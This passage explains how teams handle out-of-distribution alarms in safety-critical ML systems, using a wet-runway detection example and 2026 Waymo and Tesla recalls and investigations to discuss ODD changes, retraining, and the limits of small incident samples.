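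2. **Selection.** The fleet has 400 flagged approaches that month, and the team has time to examine 50. It groups alarms with similar features and looks at a few from each group. This approach is in a group of nine, from three airports.
3. **Labelling.** The team works out where the runway was in each image. On five of the nine approaches, the model repeatedly drew its box around only the dry part of the runway.
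4. **Judgement.** Engineers rule out a dirty lens, since the same cameras worked normally on the next flight. Every listed parameter was in range. Weather records show that it had just rained at all three airports, so the team concludes that surface condition is missing from the ODD and classifies the images as novelties.
5. **Changing the ODD.** The team can exclude wet runways, or add them as an allowed condition and improve the model.
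6. **Retraining and approval.** If it allows wet runways, it collects more images, retrains the model, repeats the tests and submits the new evidence to the authority.

The selection step can easily go wrong. A team that examines the 50 highest-scoring images might find that they all show fog, which it already understands. Grouping the alarms first makes the team more likely to look at a small, unfamiliar group.

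Excluding wet runways is faster because it leaves the model unchanged. But the system then has to determine when a runway is wet, and the airport's report may be an hour old. Allowing wet runways makes the system more useful but takes longer. The nine approaches are also too few to both train and test the model, because ruling out a failure rate of 1% would again take 299 approaches without a failure.

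If the detector uses the model's internal features, the team has to recompute the detector's reference data and threshold after retraining the model. The old alarm rate is then no longer a valid baseline, so the team also has to restart the tests for drift.

Hodge and colleagues recommend writing an update strategy before deployment. It should set out the immediate response to an alarm, how to assess its impact and how to correct the problem. They also expect developers to maintain the safety case throughout the system's life and to log any evidence that would invalidate it. In this example, the five failures would undermine any claim in the safety case that the system works throughout its ODD.

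### Flooded roads

A Waymo recall from 2026 followed much of this loop. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek in San Antonio.

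Detection therefore worked in this case, but the car responded wrongly. Waymo's recall filing gives no details of how the car recognised the water. The car may have used a model trained on images of floods, so the case isn't evidence that a general OOD detector would have worked. The company also didn't need a detector's log to notice the problem.

Waymo narrowed the operating conditions the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads with a high risk of flooding. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still developing the final remedy.

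On 20 May, Waymo robotaxis got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), Waymo said that the streets had flooded before the weather service issued a flash-flood advisory. The company said that such alerts are one of several inputs to its weather monitoring. A journalist from the newspaper was in a car that got stuck three times. The second time, it had driven into a flooded road at normal speed, which suggests that it hadn't recognised the water or had badly underestimated it.

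Waymo then paused its service in six cities. The restrictions from April were a sensible immediate measure, but they covered faster roads and depended at least partly on predicting floods. A burst water main could flood a street on a dry day, and Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked how its cars would respond to one. Even with an ODD restricted by weather, the car still needs to recognise water and stop.

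### Poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which relies on cameras and requires the driver to supervise it, has a component much more like the detectors in the runway system. This "degradation detection system" should notice when glare, dust or fog impairs the cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether the detection system fails to recognise poor visibility.

In March 2026 NHTSA moved the investigation to the stage that it must complete before it can seek a recall. The investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026). NHTSA had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal, and was examining six more. It is concerned that Full Self-Driving gave no warning until immediately before a crash. In many of the crashes, the system also lost track of the vehicle ahead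 or never detected it. In July NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

Tesla has since updated the detector. According to the company's own analysis, the new version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Even if that is right, nine cases are too few to judge the new version with much confidence. If the crashes were a random sample, three out of nine would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

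These crashes aren't a random sample, because when the detector warns the driver in time, there is usually no crash to report. Nobody can therefore calculate the detector's miss rate from them. That would require records of every occasion when visibility was poor, including those when the detector gave no warning and no crash followed. NHTSA plans to examine whether the updated system detects poor visibility better and warns drivers in time.

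### Closed freeway lanes

Another Waymo recall shows how hard it is to tell whether a correction has worked. In April and May 2026, the company's cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Six drove past signs that closed a ramp in Phoenix, and seven drove between the cones that marked a closed lane in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

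The company restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents. It began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The update made cars better at recognizing construction zones and made them slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Slowing down is a useful precaution because the car doesn't have to be certain that it is in a construction zone.

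On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, but it had not finished a remedy.

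The 13 entries in spring happened on only three dates, with five on one day and seven on another. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so these entries provide much less independent evidence than 13 unrelated ones would. Likewise, if a hundred cars pass one closure safely in a test of the remedy, this mainly shows that the software can handle that closure.

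The California DMV will lift its freeway ban once Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that the evidence must cover construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, but gives no required success rate.
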